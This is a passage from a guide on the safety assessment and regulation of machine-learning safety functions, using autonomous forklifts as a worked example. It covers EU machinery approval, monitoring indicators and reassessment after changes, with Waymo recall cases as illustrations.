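Starting with three forklifts instead of 20 would reduce the expected strikes at the unrestricted site to about 0.19 a year, but the rate per hour of operation would still be ten times what is permitted. A small start is useful when the main problem is uncertainty. Wolny and colleagues describe introducing a few machines under human supervision, using field data to check the assumptions in the safety case, and allowing more machines with less supervision as the argument gets stronger. At the warehouse, the assessor already knows about the bending workers, so waiting for field data would leave them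 exposed to a known hazard until somebody was hurt.

### European approval from 2027

In the European Union, makers assess most machines themselves. The maker assesses the risks, prepares the technical documents, declares that the machine meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE marking. For some products, the law also requires an independent assessment by an approved organisation, called a notified body.

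The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Annex I lists products that need special procedures. Part A includes any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function, and any machine with such a system built in. A notified body must always assess these systems. If the system is built into a machine that isn't otherwise on the list, the notified body assesses only that system. The manager therefore cannot learn from its certificate whether the fleet is safe at this particular dock.

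Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Their makers do not need assessment by a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards officially recognised as a way to meet the law, and few exist for AI. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards bodies said he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. The Commission also told the meeting that a delay in standards could not exempt makers from outside assessment.

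A year later, the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) recorded concern that existing standards only partly covered the new law, while guidance on AI was still pending. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a maker may need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements. A manager offered a forklift with an older certificate should ask whether it also has the supplementary one.

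### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The forklifts' detector learned from images before delivery and does not change in the warehouse. Whether the law treats it as self-evolving is in dispute. Wolny and colleagues say it does not, because they read Part A as covering only systems that keep learning after they reach the market or enter service.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the law more broadly. It accepts that most models have fixed parameters once in use, but argues that the legal test is a system's capability, not when it learns. A model trained beforehand could then count if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that training. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, since it would mean more products to certify, but its argument deserves an answer.

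The law's wording mostly favours the narrow reading. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) explains its aims in opening recitals, and Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector can no longer learn, although it is odd to call it programmed when nobody wrote its rule for recognising a person. The law also requires risk assessments to include hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen model has no such evolution.

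The reasons for the rule, however, also support outside assessment of frozen models. Recital 54 justifies such assessment by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. The forklifts' detector depends on its training data and is just as opaque after the maker freezes it. A safety engineer would have good reason to want both kinds of model assessed independently, but that doesn't establish that the legislators required it.

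The practical effect depends on how the detector reaches the warehouse:

| Detector | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen, sold separately as a protective device | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything | Notified body |
| Frozen, developed and built in by the forklift maker | Apparently no notified body | Notified body |

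The last row matters most, because Part B's entry for person detectors appears to cover devices sold on their own, and ordinary forklifts are on neither list. Two identical detectors could therefore go through different checks depending on who sells them.

The Commission has not settled the question. It is preparing a guide to the regulation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by a company that sells compliance software, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines.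 The draft on AI still lacked full approval from the editorial group.

Makers have little time left before January. IBF Solutions' *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI regulations* reports that several industry groups have asked for more time. Until there is an answer, a maker with a frozen detector would be prudent to ask a notified body for an assessment anyway. A manager can also make an assessment a condition of purchase, whatever the law turns out to require.

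### The 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product rules require third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (May 2026) explain that high-risk status is tied to third-party assessment to avoid burdening low-risk products. The forklift maker could therefore have had to comply with both the AI Act and the product rules for the same detector.

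In July 2026 the European Union changed this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers given to it by the law. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

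- risk management, training data, technical documentation and automatic logs
- information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- the maker's quality management, monitoring of products after sale and reporting of serious incidents

The data requirement could mean the forklift maker has to show that its training images suit the intended use and include people bending over pallets. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

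The main argument for the change is that it avoids double assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a maker should not need one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. A single procedure also makes it easier to examine the detector together with the scanner and brakes, and the forklifts' problem lies in that combination. The change may reduce the work less than this suggests, because the AI Act already allowed makers to include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management.

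Critics fear a gap in the protection of workers. EUROGIP says that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Timing is a further risk. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amending articles, which give the European Parliament and the Council two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by two more. The Commission has to submit the text by early April 2028 to allow for the full four months. If the Commission is late, the machinery rules will lack the AI requirements, and the AI Act will no longer supply them. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply either way.

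The move does not by itself delay protection, because the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It does leave a more lasting gap, because the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The dock workers would lose that specific right, though other EU law still requires employers to consult workers about new equipment.

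The dispute over frozen models also affects how much the delegated acts will achieve. They will cover only high-risk systems, and a system is high-risk only if it needs third-party assessment. If the narrow reading is right, a frozen detector built in by the forklift maker may avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements. Before the amendment, Wolny and colleagues noticed that a new harmonised standard could also move a person detector out of the high-risk class without any change to the detector.

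### Approval of automated road vehicles

Robotaxis are assessed differently because the Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules. A public authority normally approves each type of road vehicle before it is sold. United Nations regulations let the countries that apply them recognise each other's approvals. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. UN experts have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that combines a safety case, tests and reporting from use with an audit of the maker's safety management.

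The UN has not settled how to treat AI itself. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the UN vehicle forum gave its working group on AI another year, until June 2027, to prepare a formal document. The group is still discussing which uses of AI in vehicle safety systems the document should cover.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for vehicles that can drive themselves. The government must frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must also take continuing responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The human-driver standard gives the assessor a comparison, which the Machinery Regulation does not, but somebody still has to decide how a careful and competent driver would perform on a particular road.

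A forklift maker in Europe can thus sell a machine whose person detector is frozen on its own declaration, at least on the narrow reading, while a robotaxi maker needs a public authority's approval. The difference partly reflects who is exposed, since pedestrians cannot choose which cars they meet. That reason is weaker when visitors are exposed to the forklift too, such as a lorry driver who walks into the warehouse for a signature.

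## Watching the machine in use and reassessing after changes

The forklifts' approval depends on assumptions that could stop being true a week after the fleet starts work. Suppose the maker has fitted the second scanner, joint tests have shown that it detects 95% of the bending workers whom the other devices miss, and the assessor has lifted the restriction on the dock. The expected rate would then be about 0.11 people struck a year, just under the limit of 0.12. Slightly more traffic at the dock would push the rate over the limit.

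UL 4600 uses the term safety performance indicator for a quantity measured in use that shows whether an assumption of the safety case still holds. To write one, the assessor picks an assumption, finds something measurable that would change if the assumption became false, and sets a threshold based on how much change the acceptance criterion allows. The assessor should also agree in advance what action will follow if the threshold is crossed and name the person who must take it, because a manager with lorries waiting may prefer to collect more data rather than act.

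| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of encounters happen at the dock | Dock's share of encounters | Over 2.3% in a quarter, or more than ten dock encounters in a day | Keep people out of the dock while forklifts work there |
| The camera misses one person in 1,000, and a scanner nearly always detects that person | Disagreements in which only a scanner detects the person | Ten or more in a month, or none at all | Slow the forklifts and review the recordings |
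| The forklifts nearly always stop in good time | Near misses, in which a moving forklift comes within half a metre of a person | Five in a quarter | Stop using the route where they happened until somebody finds the cause |
| The safeguards are working | Safeguards bypassed, such as taped sensors, propped gates and altered speed limits | One | Take the forklift out of service or close the area |

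The first threshold comes from the miss rates and the scanners' performance. The aisles contribute about 0.03 strikes a year, and each percentage point of encounters at the dock adds about 0.039:

people struck per year ≈ 0.03 + 0.039 × the dock's share in per cent

The rate at which the fleet would strike people reaches the limit of 0.12 a year at a share of 2.3%. If the share rose to 20% before Christmas, the rate would be 0.81 a year, nearly seven times the limit.

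A share of 2% means about 23 dock encounters a week and 2.3% means about 27, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a quarter, the counts are 300 and 345, which are easier to tell apart. But a quarter is too long to wait if the Christmas rush has begun, so the indicator also has a daily threshold. If encounters are independent, more than ten at the dock in one day would happen by chance about once in four years.

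For the second indicator, the assessor should expect about five encounters a month in which only a scanner detects the person. Somebody has to check the recordings, since a scanner also reacts to pallets. A month with none is also suspicious, because although the camera may have improved, the scanners may have started to miss the same people. Somebody also has to check sample footage from a camera on the dock wall for people whom all the devices miss.

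The threshold for bypassed safeguards is one because a single case can exceed the monthly limit for the whole fleet. If somebody tapes over both scanners on one forklift for a month, the forklift will have about 250 encounters with only the camera to protect people. The expected number of strikes is 250 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.025, which is two and a half times what the criterion allows for all 20 forklifts in a month. The supervisor should also ask why somebody taped over the scanners, since the forklift may have been stopping needlessly.

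### Why near misses give earlier warning

Suppose there are 50 near misses for every strike, and a fleet at the limit has six near misses a year. If worn brakes triple the risk, the fleet will average 18 near misses and 0.36 strikes a year. Within the first year, there is about a 92% chance that near misses will reach the threshold of five in a quarter, but only a 30% chance that the fleet will strike anyone. A manager who counted only injuries would probably record none that year and miss the increased risk.

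Near misses help predict injuries only if both have the same causes. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes a Waymo robotaxi that stopped in May 2026 for a police officer directing traffic by hand. When passing vehicles hid the officer, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found only one collision with this cause. Any earlier cases of a car setting off too soon without hitting anything would have been a useful warning, while a count of bumpers scraped in car parks would not have been.

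Under-reporting can completely hide a change in the number of near misses. Suppose a warehouse has six near misses a year and staff report one in three, which produces two reports. If near misses rise to 18 a year, but staff report only one in nine because a new manager blames people who report, there are still two reports. Conversely, a campaign to encourage reporting can make a warehouse look more dangerous when the number of near misses hasn't changed.

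The forklifts can log near misses automatically, so fear of blame does not keep these incidents out of the record. But they cannot log a near miss with a person none of their devices detected. The warehouse should therefore compare the automatic log with staff reports and the wall camera's footage, and pay most attention to near misses that appear in only one of the three.

### The school bus recall

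Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how the company's field monitoring found an early sign of a software problem in September 2025. A release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

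The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Police did not issue a citation for it, but the first of 12 came three days later. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation that month after a media report about a car in Atlanta. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened earlier.

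Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November to stop them from illegally passing school buses, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passings and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up or dropped off. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would do so. Waymo declined on 5 December and said it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

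The operating record could not have supported that belief so soon. In January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). Suppose the number was 3,000 a week. Twelve citations in about seven weeks would then be one for every 1,800 encounters, or 0.06%. In the 18 days between the end of the rollout and Waymo's refusal, the cars would have had about 7,700 encounters. Even if they had passed no buses illegally in that time, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would show only that the rate was below 0.04%. Showing that the fix had cut the rate to a tenth would take about 18 weeks of school without a violation.

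In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles, a formal review of whether the remedy was adequate. It noted that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

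The fix may still have reduced the rate of passings even if most of them came after it. If there were 20 passings in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after, 60% came after, but the monthly rate fell from ten to three. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a report on a small news site. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

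Waymo's count of citations is also weak evidence, because a citation requires somebody to record the passing and somebody else to issue the ticket, and the count can fall simply because schools close for the summer. Better evidence would be the number of passings per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses, counted the same way before and after the fix. The NTSB notes that Austin's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, so investigators could check Waymo's count against a record that does not depend on its cars recognising the bus.

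The evidence also has to cover every cause of the danger. Waymo's engineers could replay the recorded encounters and show that the new software no longer drives on to get out of a bus's way. That would establish that they had removed one cause, but a car could still pass a bus for another reason, as one did in January 2026 after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The engineers need to test whether the car stays stopped until the bus switches off its signals, whatever might lead it to move.

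### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways in November 2025. The account below of events from April to June 2026 comes from the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The main source for the later recall is *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes. |
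| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software. |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight more cases. |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the approved conditions so that its cars will meet fewer closed lanes. |
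| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 cars. |

Waymo said the May incidents happened because the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered one.

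California's order cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers in them. Waymo replied that its recent encounters with construction zones on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway service in other states. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane cases behind the new recall either, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

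Nobody was injured, but that is weak evidence of how much danger a road crew would face if more cars drove in. None of these cases would have raised Waymo's low overall crash rate. They are near misses because a barrier meant to separate cars from workers had failed. In April, an indicator that counted entries into closed lanes would have crossed a threshold of one.

To show that the June remedy worked, Waymo would have needed to count how many closures its cars met and how many they entered. Three months without an incident after the restart would mean little if the cars had met few closures. The count should also separate closures by type, because the October and November cases involved lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and a car that responds correctly to signs at a ramp may still fail to recognise a moving police roadblock.

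The entries also came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. If 20 cars with the same software pass one row of cones correctly, that is closer to one successful trial than to 20, as with repeated runs of one staged scene. A sensible test would use many different closures, by day and night, with a person behind the wheel to intervene. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

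### Restricting part of the operating domain

California closed freeways to Waymo's cars because they had a weakness there, but left city streets open, where the company still provides more than half a million trips a week. The restriction removes the freeway risk while engineers work on the cause. The Department of Motor Vehicles has said the restriction would end with evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

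Waymo's narrower restriction of 6 November had been in place for three days when cars entered closed lanes again. It was meant to reduce encounters with closed lanes, which requires somebody to know where the closures are. A ban on all freeways rules out more trips but is far easier to enforce because it requires only a map. Until the machine can reliably recognise a condition, the boundary should probably not depend on recognising it.

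On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

The Austin school district's proposal to protect school bus stops by pausing Waymo's cars for a few hours a day was easy to enforce, since every car has a clock. The argument against it is that people would still travel at those hours, and some human drivers pass stopped buses too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. But the pause was limited to a few hours a day and Waymo had no long record with the new software, so a temporary restriction until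 it had one would have been reasonable.

If the restriction at the warehouse dock is reinstated because of problems there, it should not be lifted after another month without problems in the aisles, because that month would provide no evidence about how the machine behaves around workers who are bending.

### Reassessing after a change

The school bus recall is a warning against checking only the part that somebody has changed. Waymo's engineers changed the prediction method, and the dangerous behaviour came from an older feature that used its results. After any change to the forklifts, the assessor can proceed as follows:

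1. Write down what has changed, including changes the supplier considers harmless.
2. Mark every claim in the safety case whose evidence or assumptions depend on the changed part, then every claim that depends on its output.
3. Repeat the tests behind those claims. Also run the full set of hazardous scenarios in simulation, to look for effects nobody expected.
4. Decide claim by claim which operating hours still count.
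5. Check whether the law requires a new approval.
6. Restart with closer monitoring and a quick way to go back to the old version.

| Change | Claims most affected | Tests to repeat | Old hours that still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Miss rate; shared causes with the scanners | Independent verification images; detection delay; joint tests with bending dummies | For brakes, scanners and the mix of encounters |
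| New brakes | Stopping distance; load stays on the forks | Stops with full and empty forks, on dry and damp floors | For the detector and scanners |
| Move to another warehouse | Operating domain; list of hazardous scenarios; mix of encounters | Site survey; staged tests at the new corners and dock | For wear and breakdowns, if floors and loads are similar |
| New task, such as driving into lorries | Nearly all of them | New hazard analysis, then tests of the new task | For the parts of the job that stay the same |

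Recordings made before a change can be useful even when the operating hours from that period no longer count as evidence. The maker can run a year of recorded encounters through the retrained detector and see which people it misses. The recordings must not have been part of the detector's training data, and each is valid only until the moment when the new detector would have made the forklift behave differently. They also contain few labelled examples of people whom every device missed, unless somebody has added them from the wall camera's footage.

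A cautious restart produces evidence slowly. If only three of the 20 forklifts get the new detector, the assessor should expect fewer than one encounter a month in which only a scanner detects the person. If the detector missed people twice as often, there would be about 1.5 a month. Telling these two rates apart would take more than a year, so most of the evidence has to come from the replayed recordings and staged tests before the restart. The three-forklift trial is mainly useful for catching large and unexpected faults.

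### When a change needs a new approval

The EU's Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" for changes made after a machine has gone on sale or into service. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects this to require people who modify machinery to assess the risk. A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody changes the machine physically or digitally.
- The maker did not foresee or plan the change.
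- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- That risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A business that makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties for what it has modified. It has to assess conformity again, with a notified body if the law requires one for that product.

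If the warehouse hires a contractor to double the forklifts' speed at the dock, which the maker never planned, and the higher speed requires another scanner wired into the stopping function, the change is a substantial modification. Adding the same scanner at the old speed is not, because it reduces the risk. If the warehouse itself retrains the detector and the new version misses more people, whether the change is a substantial modification depends on whether the extra risk requires a new protective device, and lawyers could disagree about that.

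An update that the maker planned falls outside the definition of a substantial modification, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Waymo's August 2025 release was such an update, although the Machinery Regulation does not cover robotaxis. But if a notified body has certified the detector, the maker must tell that body about any change that could affect conformity, and may need an addition to the certificate.

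Moving forklifts to a cold store is not a substantial modification either, because the machines have not changed. But the move could raise the risk more than any software update would, because the detector has never been trained or tested on workers in hoods. The assessor should therefore state in the approval that it ends when the fleet moves to another site or starts a new task.
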